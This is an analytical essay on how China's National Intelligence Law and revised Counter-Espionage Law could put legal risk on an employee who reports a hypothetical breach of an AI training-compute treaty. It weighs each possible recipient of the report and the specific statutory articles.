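# Chinese secrecy, counter-espionage and intelligence laws as barriers to insider reporting on AI

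## Who could report a breach of an AI treaty, and to whom

Several proposals for an international treaty on advanced AI would cap the computing power used to train a model, and they rely partly on people who work on the models to report breaches. China is home to some of the leading AI developers outside the United States. It also has broad laws on state secrets, espionage and intelligence work, all of which its legislature has passed or widened since 2017. An employee of a Chinese AI or chip company who reported a breach might therefore commit an offence. The risk depends heavily on who receives the report and on whether the Chinese government already knew of the breach.

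Here, an "insider report" means an employee or contractor disclosing wrongdoing they know about through their work. The disclosure can be to anyone, such as a manager or a newspaper.

### Why insiders matter

Training a large model leaves traces that outsiders can look for. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) reviews ten ways to detect forbidden data centres and training runs, including satellite images, customs records and measurements of electricity use. Infrared images can show the heat of a large computing site, and outsiders can estimate how much computation it performs from its power supply. But an owner can hide the site underground or inside a power station, and the power estimates are so rough that they may reveal only large violations.

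There is also a large gap between locating a data centre and knowing what its chips are doing, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out. A company could run a permitted service and a forbidden training run in the same declared building. Tests of its public products would miss any model that it kept for internal use. Developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many smaller sites, which gives inspectors less to find.

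Technical devices could close some of this gap. Baker and colleagues describe security features inside the chips, taps on the links between chips, and sensors that record power use, though they expect violators to be able to get round these until much more research is done. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, is more hopeful, arguing that cryptographic methods could let the United States and China check each other's AI work without seeing each other's secrets. If such methods covered all AI computing, a treaty would have less need of insiders. But Harack expects a full system to take a few years, and would not rely on today's commercial version against an attack by a great power. The method also checks only the computations a developer submits, so it cannot by itself expose undeclared chips.

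The people who took part, usually a large number, would know about such chips. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in the technical papers for three well-known models: 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. Those lists probably leave out suppliers' staff and the workers who build and maintain data centres. Cheating on the technical devices would also require people. An interviewee with experience in hardware manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many employees of a chip manufacturer would normally learn of a change to an existing chip's design, because several layers of staff have to approve it.

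There are fewer likely informants than these numbers suggest. All three models are American, and a Chinese team might be smaller. A government that meant to cheat could confine the work to a few vetted people and watch them closely. Wasil and colleagues note that it could also physically or digitally block staff from contacting inspectors. Automation shrinks the pool further, because the contributor counts come from 2023 and 2024 and AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. Baker and colleagues rate the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes as unclear, since it depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal they are. However, these programmes are cheap, have precedents and need no new technology.

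Treaty designers are fairly confident in insider reporting. The draft text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes individuals as a key source of information and would protect those who report concealed chips, undeclared data centres or prohibited training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates whistleblower programmes as highly feasible within a year. That may be a fair estimate of how fast someone could set up a reporting channel, but an employee in China would still have to reach it without committing a crime.

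### No treaty limiting advanced AI is in force

No treaty that limits the development of advanced AI is in force anywhere, so this discussion of reporting a breach is hypothetical. The closest treaty is a convention on AI and human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which the Council of Europe (2026) describes as the first legally binding treaty of its kind. It had 21 signatories in June 2026. The European Union ratified it on 15 May 2026, according to the Dutch government's treaty database entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. The convention concerns how AI affects people's rights and does not limit AI training.

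The United States and China have talked about AI repeatedly in 2026 without agreeing on such a ceiling. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May and in Washington in September. The Washington summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*), although US officials had announced plans for an incident line on AI risk. The White House also said the two countries had set up a channel for discussing AI's risks and benefits. Analysts quoted in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) thought substantial cooperation was unlikely soon, because both governments see AI as a field of economic and military competition.

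The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That understanding covers the use of AI in war, so a company could train a model of any size without breaching it. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the presidents should meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

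### An engineer with evidence

Suppose China has joined a treaty that forbids any training run above 10<sup>26</sup> floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs. (Wasil and colleagues put the most powerful models of 2024 at about 10<sup>25</sup>.) A Chinese citizen works in China as an engineer for a private AI company, under a contract with a confidentiality clause. The engineer obtains logs of a training run in the ordinary course of the job. The logs have no secrecy marking.

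The logs are good evidence because the size of a run follows from a few numbers:

total operations = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × share of the peak achieved × seconds of running time

In this invented case, the company declared a run on 20,000 chips for 100 days. If each chip has a peak of 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second and achieves 40 per cent of it, the declared run uses about 7 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which is within the limit. The logs show that the run used 50,000 chips, so the true total is about 1.7 × 10<sup>26</sup>.

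Besides the breach, the same figures show how much computing power the company has and how well it uses it, which would interest a competitor or a foreign intelligence service. They may also show which chips it uses. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said in November that Nvidia's H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, so logs that listed a better Nvidia chip could also point to a breach of American export controls. An engineer who wanted to report only the treaty violation would have to remove much of this information, which might make the evidence less convincing.

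The case has two versions, and the logs could be identical in both. In a company-concealed breach, the company has hidden the run from the Chinese government and other states. In a state-approved breach, the Chinese government ordered, permitted or knowingly tolerated the run.

Whether the company deceived Beijing or had its approval matters for every legal question that follows. If the company deceived Beijing, the government has a reason to want the information, because the company is breaking China's promise without its consent and officials could stop the run and punish the company. A report to the right Chinese office might then be lawful and even welcome, though officials could still object if the engineer told a foreigner first. If Beijing approved the run, the logs are evidence against the government. The offices that would receive a domestic report answer to the leadership that allowed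 the breach, and officials of the same state would decide whether the logs contained a secret. Only someone outside the government's control could be expected to act on them.

Research on verification has concentrated on the harder case, in which the state itself hides the breach. Baker and colleagues look for methods that would work even if chip designers, manufacturers and cloud providers all colluded under government direction. Breaches hidden by a company rather than the state get less attention, though Chinese law is most likely to help with them.

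An engineer may not know which version is true. A manager might say that "the authorities" had cleared the run, but could be lying or repeating a promise that a city official made without authorisation from Beijing. The engineer would have to decide whom to report to before finding out.

### Who could receive the report

There are seven possible recipients of the logs. What each could usefully do with them differs between the two versions, leaving aside whether the engineer may lawfully hand them over.

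| Recipient | Company-concealed breach | State-approved breach |
|---|---|---|
| The employer | Senior managers who did not know could stop the run; those who did could bury the report | Managers could do little without official consent |
| A Chinese regulator | Could investigate the company and correct the breach | Would have to act against its own government's decision |
| The state security organs | Could investigate the company | Would have a leak to investigate |
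| The Chinese public | Could press officials to act, if the post stayed online | Could do the same, but censors would have more reason to delete the post |
| A foreign journalist | Could publish, alerting Beijing and other governments at once | Could alert other governments |
| A foreign government | Could raise the matter privately with Beijing | Could confront Beijing or invoke the treaty |
| A treaty body | Could ask China to investigate | Could seek an inspection |

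The obvious regulator today would be the Cyberspace Administration of China, which supervises generative AI services offered to the public, although a government that joined a treaty might well give the task to another office. The treaty body is a hypothetical international organisation that would check whether states keep the agreement. A report to the employer, the regulator or the state security organs can stay inside the country, but foreigners can read a public post, and the engineer may find it hard to argue that it was meant only for a Chinese audience.

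### How Chinese law fits together

Chinese law has several layers, and the Communist Party stands above them. The constitution describes the Party's leadership as the defining feature of the political system, and Party commissions set national security policy and oversee the police, prosecutors and courts. The National People's Congress, the national legislature, and its Standing Committee pass statutes, which no court can strike down as unconstitutional. The State Council, China's cabinet, issues regulations to implement the statutes, and ministries issue more detailed rules for their own fields. The Supreme People's Court issues interpretations to instruct lower courts how to apply a statute, for instance how much harm an offender must cause before a heavier sentence applies.

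Only a statute can create a crime or a punishment that takes away a person's liberty, so a ministry could not make the engineer a criminal by issuing its own rule. But the national security statutes use broad terms, and officials decide much of what those terms mean. For example, a statute forbids people to disclose state secrets, while government departments draw up the lists of subjects that count as secret and do not publish all of the lists. The engineer could read every published statute and still not know whether the number of chips in a cluster was on a secrecy list.

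The Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's civilian intelligence and counter-intelligence ministry, has the largest role in such cases. Founded in 1983, it combines work that the United States divides between the CIA and the counter-intelligence side of the FBI. The MSS and its provincial and local offices make up the state security organs, which enforce the Counter-Espionage Law. They are separate from the ordinary police, who are under the Ministry of Public Security, but have the same powers to detain, question and arrest in national security cases. Because the state security organs also investigate leaks, an engineer who took the logs to one of their offices would be reporting to leak investigators.

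They can pursue a case through administrative or criminal punishment. An agency imposes administrative punishment itself, without a trial. The penalty can be a warning, a fine, confiscation of property or a short detention, normally of no more than 15 days. The person can appeal to a higher office or sue the agency. Criminal punishment requires a prosecution and a conviction in court, and for the most serious national security offences it extends to life imprisonment or death. An engineer whose conduct is too minor for a prosecution can still receive an administrative penalty.

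Suspects can also be detained long before a verdict. Police or state security officers can hold a suspect for up to 37 days before prosecutors must decide whether to approve a formal arrest. In cases of endangering national security, officers can instead use residential surveillance at a designated location, which means confining the suspect outside the ordinary detention system, at a place the officers choose. An engineer could be confined this way for up to six months without ever being charged.

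### What counts as legal jeopardy

Legal jeopardy therefore has to include detention of either kind, fines, prosecution, exit bans and civil claims by an employer, as well as the chance of a prison sentence. An exit ban stops a named person from leaving China, and officials can impose one without charging that person with anything. The company could also sue the engineer for damages, without any official being involved, for breaking the confidentiality clause or disclosing trade secrets.

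The definition excludes dismissal, rejection by other employers and pressure on relatives because these can follow a report that broke no law. They may deter an engineer just as strongly.

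## The 2017 National Intelligence Law: the duty to assist and to keep silent

The National Intelligence Law is probably the best-known Chinese security law abroad, mostly because Article 7 obliges citizens and organisations to help with intelligence work. Article 7 became a central argument against Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, when governments were deciding whether to let it build their networks. The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC, 2023) has warned American firms that Chinese security laws may compel their local Chinese staff to assist intelligence efforts. The text of the National Intelligence Law does not forbid every report about an employer, though an engineer who knew it only by reputation might assume it does.

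The legislature passed the law on 27 June 2017, and it took effect the next day. The Chinese text, the National People's Congress' *中华人民共和国国家情报法* (2017), has 32 articles. The National People's Congress' *关于修改《中华人民共和国国境卫生检疫法》等六部法律的决定* (2018) amended only the law's list of departments that help to resettle people who have contributed to intelligence work, and left Article 7 unchanged. The 2018 version was still the latest in March 2026, according to a translation by Japan's trade promotion agency, JETRO's *中華人民共和国国家情報法（仮訳）* (2026).

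### What an employee must do

Under Article 7, every organisation and citizen must support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work "in accordance with law", and keep any secrets they know about that work. The engineer, as a citizen, and the company, as an organisation, both owe these duties to the intelligence branches of the state security organs, the ordinary police and the military.

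Under Article 14, agencies lawfully carrying out intelligence work may ask the relevant organisations and citizens for necessary help. Article 16 allows officers who have approval and show identification to enter restricted premises, question people, and inspect or take files and other materials.

Article 11 requires the agencies to collect information about acts that harm China's national security and interests and have a foreign connection. Foreigners can commit the act, instigate or fund others to commit it, or collude with people in China. The agencies use the information to help prevent, stop and punish such acts.

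Article 8 sets some limits by requiring intelligence work to follow the law, respect human rights and protect the lawful rights and interests of individuals and organisations. However, the Intelligence Law has no procedure for suspending an improper request while someone challenges it.

Article 28 penalizes people who obstruct intelligence work, and Article 29 penalizes people who leak state secrets connected with it. In either case, an agency can recommend that the person's employer discipline them, or the state security organs or police can give a warning or up to 15 days' detention. The Intelligence Law has no prison terms of its own, so people whose conduct amounts to a crime face prosecution under the criminal law.

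These penalties do not cover every breach of the duties. A citizen must help, but no article sets a penalty for simply declining. A citizen must also keep all the secrets of intelligence work, but Article 29 applies only to those that are state secrets, meaning matters that officials have classified by legal procedure. A citizen can therefore break the duty of silence without being liable to a penalty under this law.

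### The dispute over Article 7

Murray Scot Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, argued that the law moves citizens' duties from defence to offence. The 2014 Counter-Espionage Law mainly required people to help stop spying against China, while the Intelligence Law also requires them to help China gather intelligence. Tanner noted that Article 2 ties intelligence work to a concept of national security that includes the economy, technology and culture. The law does not define "intelligence" and gives people no explicit right to refuse to answer questions.

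Much of the text supports Tanner. Article 10 allows the agencies to work abroad as well as at home, and Article 2 makes informing major national decisions part of their job, so their role goes well beyond catching spies. The law is less clear about how much a citizen must do. The words "support, assist and cooperate" imply that an agency is already doing the work, so Article 7 is weak evidence that citizens must collect information on their own initiative. How strong the duty appears also depends on the translation. Tanner's version of Article 14 lets agencies "demand" help, while the version in the Government of Canada's *China’s intelligence law and the country’s future intelligence competitions* lets them "request" it. The Chinese verb, *yaoqiu*, can mean either.

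Tanner thought the drafters had softened the law slightly, because a May 2017 draft listed "enterprises" among those who had to help, while the final text refers only to "organisations". Carlsson (2025), in *Kinas underrättelselag*, concludes instead that the legislature chose a general word to cover every kind of organisation. Carlsson is more convincing, since a company is an organisation in any ordinary sense. The change would not help the engineer anyway, because officers could approach any member of staff as a citizen.

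Jeremy Daum, an American scholar of Chinese law at Yale, thinks foreign commentators make too much of Article 7. He argues that the article has no enforcement mechanism of its own, that the law leaves "intelligence" undefined, and that the duty binds people only "in accordance with law".

The point about enforcement is correct as a matter of wording, and a comparison with the Counter-Espionage Law strengthens it. Article 60 of the 2023 revision (China Daily, *Counterespionage Law of the People’s Republic of China*, 2023) allows up to 10 days' detention and a fine of up to 30,000 yuan for a person who knows of someone else's spying crime and refuses to give investigators evidence. Article 59 penalizes refusing access to data. The legislature evidently could have written a similar penalty for refusal into the Intelligence Law, but did not.

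The Intelligence Law does not define "obstruct", so officials could treat a refusal to help as obstruction. The Strategist's *Huawei and the ambiguity of China's intelligence and counter-espionage laws* quotes 2017 implementing rules for the Counter-Espionage Law that already treat people who refuse help they legally owe as intentionally obstructing the state security organs. Those rules interpret a different statute, which the legislature has since revised, but the same organs work under both laws. Article 70 of the Counter-Espionage Law also lets them apply its relevant provisions to other threats to national security. A person who refused a request under the Intelligence Law might therefore also face the stricter Counter-Espionage Law.

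Daum and Tanner agree that the law does not define "intelligence." Officials in China largely decide what such terms mean, so the vagueness is more likely to help the agencies. It might protect a citizen if independent courts read the duty narrowly.

The phrase "in accordance with law" has a similar weakness. It could mean that citizens must help only where another statute says how, or that they need obey only lawful requests. Huawei's Chinese law firm, Zhong Lun, relied on limits of this kind in a 37-page opinion, arguing that the agencies could not force a company to act against its legitimate interests. Yang (2019), in *Is Huawei compelled by Chinese law to help with espionage?*, put the argument to other lawyers. Wang Congwei, a partner at a Beijing firm, said that Huawei could not refuse a request for data stored in China. A partner at another Chinese firm knew of no case in which a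 company had refused and saw no way to litigate. Yang found no public example of a company resisting such a request, other than by leaving the country, so the limit seems to be untested.

Gu Bin of Beijing Foreign Studies University has defended the law in the *Financial Times*. In the passages quoted in The Diplomat's *The Real Danger of China's National Intelligence Law* (2019), Gu accepts that citizens must support intelligence work but argues that Article 7 "does not authorize pre-emptive spying" and that the work must be defensive. The best support for the claim that it must be defensive is Article 11, which deals with harm to China. But that article lists what the agencies must collect and does not forbid them to collect anything else. Its aims include preventing harm, which can require acting first, and no article confines intelligence work to defence. Gu is more convincing in denying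 that Article 7 itself authorises spying, because the agencies' powers come from other articles.

The law's duty to help an intelligence agency is different from a duty to watch one's neighbours, although an agency could ask someone to do that. The Diplomat therefore went too far when it replied that Gu had in effect admitted that citizens must spy on one another, and compared the law to the denunciations of the Cultural Revolution.

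The argument over wording may matter less than it seems. An engineer who found a gap in Article 7 would still have to invoke it when dealing with state security officers. Carlsson thinks the law made no practical difference to Chinese citizens, because the pressure to cooperate comes from the party-state's power and from custom. The Government of Canada publication likewise describes the law as largely codifying existing practice.

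### Does the duty of silence cover the logs?

If a company conceals a breach and no intelligence agency is involved, the duty of silence probably does not apply to the engineer's logs. The number of chips is then a business secret, not a secret of intelligence work, so the engineer could give it to a manager, a regulator or even a foreign journalist without breaking Article 7. The engineer has not violated the duty to assist either, because no agency has asked for help. Other laws may well forbid the disclosure, especially to a foreigner.

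A state-approved breach is harder to assess, but state approval alone would not make a training run intelligence work. If an industry ministry allowed the run so that China could keep up with American developers, Article 7 would still not cover the logs. It probably would cover them if an intelligence agency had commissioned the model, or if the MSS had helped to hide the 30,000 undeclared chips from inspectors. Either could happen at a private company, because Article 12 allows intelligence agencies to form cooperative relationships with organisations and give them work. If officials had also classified the project, the engineer could face the penalties in Article 29 for leaking it.

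The engineer might know none of this. The duty of silence covers secrets that a person knows, but Article 7 is unclear on whether the person must also know that an agency was involved. Officers could argue that knowing the number of chips was enough.

The penalty for leaking is the same whether the recipient is Chinese or foreign, but the recipient matters under Article 11. If the engineer sent the logs to a foreign government or a treaty body, officials could call this collusion with foreigners against China's interests, and the agencies would then have a duty to collect information on it. Even a report to a Chinese office might qualify if a foreign organisation had encouraged or paid for it, which could be a problem for a treaty that offered rewards. Article 11 does not make any of this an offence, but it could make the engineer a target of intelligence collection. The Government of Canada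 publication suggests that targets could extend beyond spies, terrorists and dissidents, since the 2017 counter-espionage rules also cover publishing information that endangers state security.

The law contains one protection for informants. Under Article 27, anyone may report an intelligence agency or its staff for abusing their powers or breaking the law. Nobody may retaliate, and the agencies must provide a channel for complaints and keep the informant's identity confidential. Article 27 does not protect someone who reports a company. It might help if an agency had built the model without permission, but probably not if the leadership had approved it.

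Chinese officials do not seem to regard the Intelligence Law as their main protection against leaks from AI companies. In July 2026, the U.S.-Asia Law Institute's *This Week in Asian Law* summarised a Reuters report on meetings between the Ministry of Commerce and technology firms including Alibaba and ByteDance. Officials had discussed making any leak or theft of proprietary AI technology an offence under a different national security statute. They would have had less reason to consider this if Article 7 already covered such leaks.

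### Finding the source

The Intelligence Law is more dangerous to the engineer after the report, when an agency wants to know who made it. Under Article 14, the agency could ask the company for help. Officers could use Article 16 to question colleagues and obtain records of who had opened the logs. The company would have its own reasons to help, particularly if the disclosure had embarrassed it.

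State security officers traced sources this way long before 2017. In April 2004, the Beijing State Security Bureau sent Yahoo's Beijing office a *Notice of Evidence Collection* (2004). The bureau was investigating a suspected leak of state secrets to foreigners and asked for one email account's registration details, login times, internet addresses and relevant messages from the previous two months. According to Yang, a court sentenced the journalist Shi Tao to 10 years in prison in 2005 after Yahoo provided information on Shi's emails.

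The bureau relied on the Criminal Procedure Law and referred to a case already under investigation. Articles 14 and 16 of the Intelligence Law do not mention a criminal case, so an agency could start asking questions before anyone had opened one. This may be the main practical difference the law makes for an engineer who hoped to stay anonymous.

The duty of silence would also work against the engineer. If officers asked a colleague to say who had copied the logs, the inquiry could be a secret of intelligence work, which the colleague would have to keep. A colleague who warned the engineer might be penalized for obstruction, or for leaking if the inquiry was a state secret. So the engineer might not know that colleagues had already spoken to the MSS.

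Chinese authorities may still be able to reach colleagues who have moved abroad. Carlsson reads the law as covering Chinese citizens wherever they live, and adds that officials can put pressure on people abroad, whatever their citizenship, through their relatives or property in China. Zhong Lun, by contrast, argued that the law does not bind Huawei's employees outside China, and a Chinese vice-minister said in 2019 that Beijing asks companies to obey local law when they operate overseas.

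An agency could use the same powers after a lawful interview with foreign inspectors to question the engineer about what was said. The inspectors' promise of confidentiality would not bind Chinese officers, and the engineer might have to keep the questioning secret from the inspectors. Even the prospect of questioning may discourage people from talking. In January 2024 the MSS published ten situations that could lead to an investigation under the Counter-Espionage Law, as Hsia (2024) reported for Radio Free Asia. The ministry called them "10 Cups of Tea", because "drinking tea" is a common Chinese expression for such questioning.

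Article 7 could also make outsiders doubt a genuine informant. A foreign journalist or treaty inspector who received the logs would have to consider whether an intelligence agency had asked the engineer to pass on false ones. The engineer's denial would not settle the question, because someone working for an agency would have a legal duty to deny it too.

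## The 2023 Counter-Espionage Law revision: when a report counts as spying

The Counter-Espionage Law is a greater risk to the engineer than the Intelligence Law, because a person can commit espionage under it without dealing with any intelligence agency, for example by giving certain documents to a foreign newspaper. The legislature passed the law in 2014 and revised it on 26 April 2023, with effect from 1 July 2023. The revision widened the definition of espionage and gave the state security organs new investigative powers.

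### The definition in Article 4(3)

Article 4 lists six kinds of espionage. Most involve a spy organisation, its agents or an enemy. Article 4(3) is the most likely to apply to an insider report, because it covers foreigners who are not spies. In the Chinese text from the National People's Congress, the part that concerns information has four elements:

- **A foreign party:** an institution, organisation or individual from outside China, other than a spy organisation or its agent.
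- **A link to that party:** the foreign party acts itself, instigates or funds someone else to act, or has a person or organisation in China acting in collusion with it.
- **An act:** stealing, prying into, buying or illegally providing.
- **An object:** state secrets, intelligence, or "other documents, data, materials or items" relating to national security and interests.

A report to a Chinese manager or regulator should fall outside Article 4(3), which requires a foreign party, unless a foreigner instigated or funded the report. A report to a foreign journalist or a treaty body has to be checked against each element of the article.

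### Is the recipient foreign?

A foreign newspaper and a foreign government plainly qualify. A treaty body based abroad probably does too, even if China is a member, because Article 4(3) has no exception for international organisations.

The recipient can also be inside China. The State Council's 2017 implementing rules treat the Chinese branches and offices of foreign organisations as foreign, along with anyone living in China who is not a Chinese citizen. Giving the logs to a foreign newspaper's Beijing bureau, or to a foreign colleague in China, would therefore meet this element. The State Council wrote the rules for the 2014 law, but the revision keeps the terms they define. CISTEC, a Japanese centre that advises companies on trade controls, recommended the rules in June 2023 as a guide to the new text.

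A foreign government is the riskiest recipient, because the official who takes the logs may work for an intelligence service. Article 4(2) makes it espionage to accept a task from a spy organisation or its agent, regardless of the information involved. Under the 2017 rules, the MSS decides who counts as a spy organisation or agent, and the engineer cannot check this beforehand.

### Is an unprompted report collusion?

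If the engineer writes to a journalist without being asked, nobody has instigated or paid for the report, which leaves collusion. The 2017 rules describe three forms of collusion: planning or carrying out espionage together with a foreign party, accepting its money or instructions, and making contact with it and obtaining its support or help.

If an engineer sends logs anonymously and nobody replies, the act is hard to fit into any of these, because the engineer has received no help. This is probably the engineer's best argument based on the wording, but few useful reports would end without further contact. A careful journalist would ask how the logs were made and suggest a safer way to send the rest. An inspector might promise to protect the engineer's identity. Officials could call any of this support or help.

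The definition is also circular. Contact and help amount to collusion only when the person goes on to commit espionage that endangers national security, yet collusion is part of what makes the conduct espionage. Officials would probably decide that the engineer had spied and then describe the correspondence as collusion. They could also use Article 4(6), which covers "other espionage activities" and might apply even to the anonymous envelope.

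Help from a treaty body could make an insider's report more likely to count as spying. The 2017 rules define funding to include premises and supplies as well as money, so officials might treat a secure phone from the treaty body as funding. A public invitation to report breaches is less clearly instigation, since the Chinese verb, *zhishi*, usually means directing someone to do something.

### What does "illegally" add?

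The relevant act is "illegally providing", because the engineer obtained the logs through normal work and so has not stolen or pried into anything. Copying files without permission would weaken that defence.

The official English translation, published by China Daily, says "illegally purchasing or providing", which suggests that a purchase must also be illegal. But in the Chinese text, the word for "illegally", *feifa*, comes directly before "provide" and seems to apply only to that verb. The 2014 text is clearer because it puts "or" between "buy" and "illegally provide". A newspaper or treaty body that paid for the logs could therefore meet this element even if no other law forbade the purchase.

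Article 4(3) covers providing information only if doing so is also illegal for some other reason, but it does not specify the other law. Officials might cite the rules on state secrets, trade secrets or data exports. The confidentiality clause in the engineer's contract is a weaker basis, since breaking a contract does not in itself violate a statute.

This word is the most promising place for a treaty to protect informants. If a Chinese statute allowed employees to send specified evidence to a treaty body, sending it would no longer be illegal, and the legislature would not need to rewrite the definition of espionage. Without such a statute, the engineer would have to show that no Chinese law forbade the disclosure, including laws whose secrecy lists are unpublished.

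### Which information counts?

In 2014 this paragraph covered only state secrets and intelligence. The revision added other documents, data, materials and items related to *guojia anquan he liyi*, "national security and interests". Some English versions have only "national security", while the official translation has "national security or interests". Read strictly, the Chinese "and" would require a link to both, but that is unlikely to help the engineer much, because the same phrase describes a broad field of state concern in the legal definition of a state secret.

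Material in the added category, unlike a state secret, does not have to be classified, so the lack of a secrecy marking on the engineer's logs is no defence under Article 4(3).

The change may still be smaller than it looks. "Intelligence" in Chinese criminal law already includes unpublished information bearing on national security, even if it isn't classified, so officials could probably have treated the logs as intelligence before 2023. The new wording matters more for things that are awkward to call intelligence, such as a chip or a collection of published data. It also means officials don't have to argue about what counts as intelligence.

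Officials could easily link the logs to national security. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) describes an article by MSS head Chen Yixin that lists six major risks from AI, beginning with threats to China's political security. Officials also worry about commercial technology. In talks with AI companies, they discussed both leaks and limits on foreign access to China's best models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). In September 2026 the Ministry of Commerce threatened to use the Counter-Espionage Law against American spying on Chinese companies, according to China Daily's *China firmly against US espionage activities* (2026).

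Not every AI record is a national security document. The case for treating it as one would be weak for a declared data centre's electricity bill, but much stronger for logs showing 30,000 undeclared chips, especially if the logs also revealed how China had obtained them.

Article 4(3) covers documents that relate to national security and interests, even if disclosing them does no harm, and it has no exception for a good motive. In a company-concealed breach, the engineer could argue that exposing the run served China's interests by helping it keep its promise, which might persuade an official to be lenient. In a state-approved breach, the argument would probably persuade nobody, because the same government would have decided that the run was in the national interest.

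### The case for the revision and the complaint of vagueness

Wu Yuliang, who presented the first draft to legislators in August 2022, argued that spies were using a wider range of people and more covert methods, in more fields. The National People's Congress's legislative record also includes more specific complaints about the 2014 law, namely that its concept of espionage was unclear and too narrow and that officers lacked administrative powers. In April 2023 the drafters described the new list of protected objects as a "moderate" expansion.

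Some of the expansion is easy to defend. Cao (2023), in *Counter-Espionage Law revised to safeguard national security*, highlights the rule that cyberattacks on state organs are espionage. The drafters also made some concessions by specifying which officials must approve certain searches and, after public comments, adjusting the fines for minor violations to make them more proportionate.

Foreign critics focus on the documents and data added to the definition of espionage. The American law firm Pillsbury concluded that information related to national security and interests now has the same protection as state secrets. This is roughly true of the definition but not of the whole law. Articles 14 and 61, for instance, which forbid illegal possession of documents, apply only to state secrets. An engineer who kept unclassified logs at home would not break those articles, though sending the logs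 abroad might still be espionage.

Japan's foreign ministry warns its citizens that the law does not make clear which organisations are spy organisations or which acts are spying, and that officials may interpret it unpredictably. This criticism is harder to answer because the legislature set out to clarify the definition but kept the catch-all in Article 4(6) and added a category with no stated boundary.

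The MSS has replied that the law is aimed at "a very small number of illegal and criminal acts" (Global Times, *National security authorities refute speculations that China’s Counter-Espionage Law poses data security*, 2023). Even if officers use the law that way, an engineer still can't tell from this whether sending a particular log is safe. Liu (2024), in *Numerous espionage activities thwarted since Counter-Espionage Law revision*, credits the revision with helping to stop foreign operations, including one by Britain's MI6. But spying for MI6 was already espionage under the 2014 definition, so that case does little to justify the wider definition.

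### Use against companies

The state security organs were pursuing companies before the new definition took effect in July 2023. The case best known abroad is Capvision, a consultancy that paid industry experts to answer clients' questions. In May 2023 state television reported that officers had searched its offices in several cities. The authorities could already carry out such raids under the older rules.

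Officials have given more detail about cases in the seed industry. The Chinese-language edition of Global Times (2024) reported that state security organs had investigated nearly 100 people in 2022 and 2023 and taken action against 11 companies. It said that Zhu, a former general manager of an agricultural technology company, had sold five parent strains of rice for more than the normal price to a company in China that a foreign intelligence agency had set up. Zhu reportedly knew that selling seeds abroad was illegal.

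Zhu was selling for profit to a front for an intelligence agency, so the case is quite different from an unpaid report to a journalist. But it shows that officials treat commercial research as a national security matter, and that a buyer who looks Chinese may turn out to be foreign.

### Finding the source

The revision turned several loosely described powers into a fuller procedure and added new ones. Some of the changes limit what officers can do.

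| Matter | 2014 law | 2023 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting electronic devices | Allowed, with no level of approval stated | A city-level or higher state security chief must approve |
| Obtaining records | Files, materials and items | Documents, data, materials and items |
| Administrative summons | None | Up to 8 hours, or 24 in some cases |
| Official finding on whether material is secret | No procedure | Secrecy departments decide in suspected criminal cases |
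| Espionage too minor to prosecute | No detention or fine | Up to 15 days' detention, a fine, or both |
| Refusing evidence about a known spying crime | Employer discipline or up to 15 days' detention | A warning or up to 10 days' detention, with a possible fine |

Suppose a foreign newspaper reports that the company secretly used 50,000 chips. Article 26 gives officers a second way, besides the Intelligence Law, to obtain the company's access records. They may take only what the assignment requires, but they decide what it requires. Article 25 would then let them inspect the phones and laptops of the people who had opened the logs. Because it covers "relevant" individuals, officers could inspect a colleague's phone even if nobody suspected the colleague.

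Article 32 requires people to provide information and evidence truthfully when state security organs investigate espionage, and forbids them to refuse. It has no exception for people who would incriminate themselves or who have promised to keep a source's name secret. Article 41 requires telecoms and internet companies to assist with these investigations. Article 37 also permits technical investigation, which in China generally means covert surveillance, once "strict approval formalities" are complete.

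If the evidence pointed to the engineer, Article 27 would allow a summons. Officers can normally question a person for up to 8 hours, or up to 24 if the case is complex and the person may face administrative detention or is suspected of a crime. They must give the reason for the summons and may not issue one summons straight after another. They must also tell the family, unless that is impossible or could hinder the investigation. These limits offer some protection, but they apply only to the summons. To hold the engineer longer, officers could open a criminal case and use detention or residential surveillance.

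Zhong Lun's *Navigating China's National Security Compliance* explains that the state security organs handle both administrative and criminal cases. A request for records can therefore become a criminal case within the same organisation. Article 39 requires the organs to open a criminal case when officers find espionage that may be a crime.

The status of the logs then becomes important. Article 38 provides for national or provincial secrecy departments to determine whether material is a state secret or intelligence, and to assess the damage. This classification happens after the fact, so the engineer would learn the result only once the case had begun. Article 38 sets no fixed deadline for the determination and gives the suspect no role in it. Article 68 does not list these findings among the decisions a person can appeal.

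Article 38 does not mention the "other documents, data, materials or items" that the legislature added in 2023. This is probably because the finding it provides for applies to criminal cases, and the main offence of passing information abroad covers state secrets and intelligence. For an administrative penalty, the state security organs could apparently decide that unclassified logs relate to national security without asking the secrecy departments. The wider definition may therefore matter most in cases that never reach a criminal court.

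### Colleagues and employers as informants

Article 16 requires any citizen or organisation that discovers espionage to report it promptly to the state security organs, and any office or company that receives such a report to pass it on immediately. This creates a risk for an engineer who tries several channels. If the engineer told a regulator about the breach and mentioned an earlier conversation with a foreign journalist, the regulator might feel obliged to forward the matter to state security.

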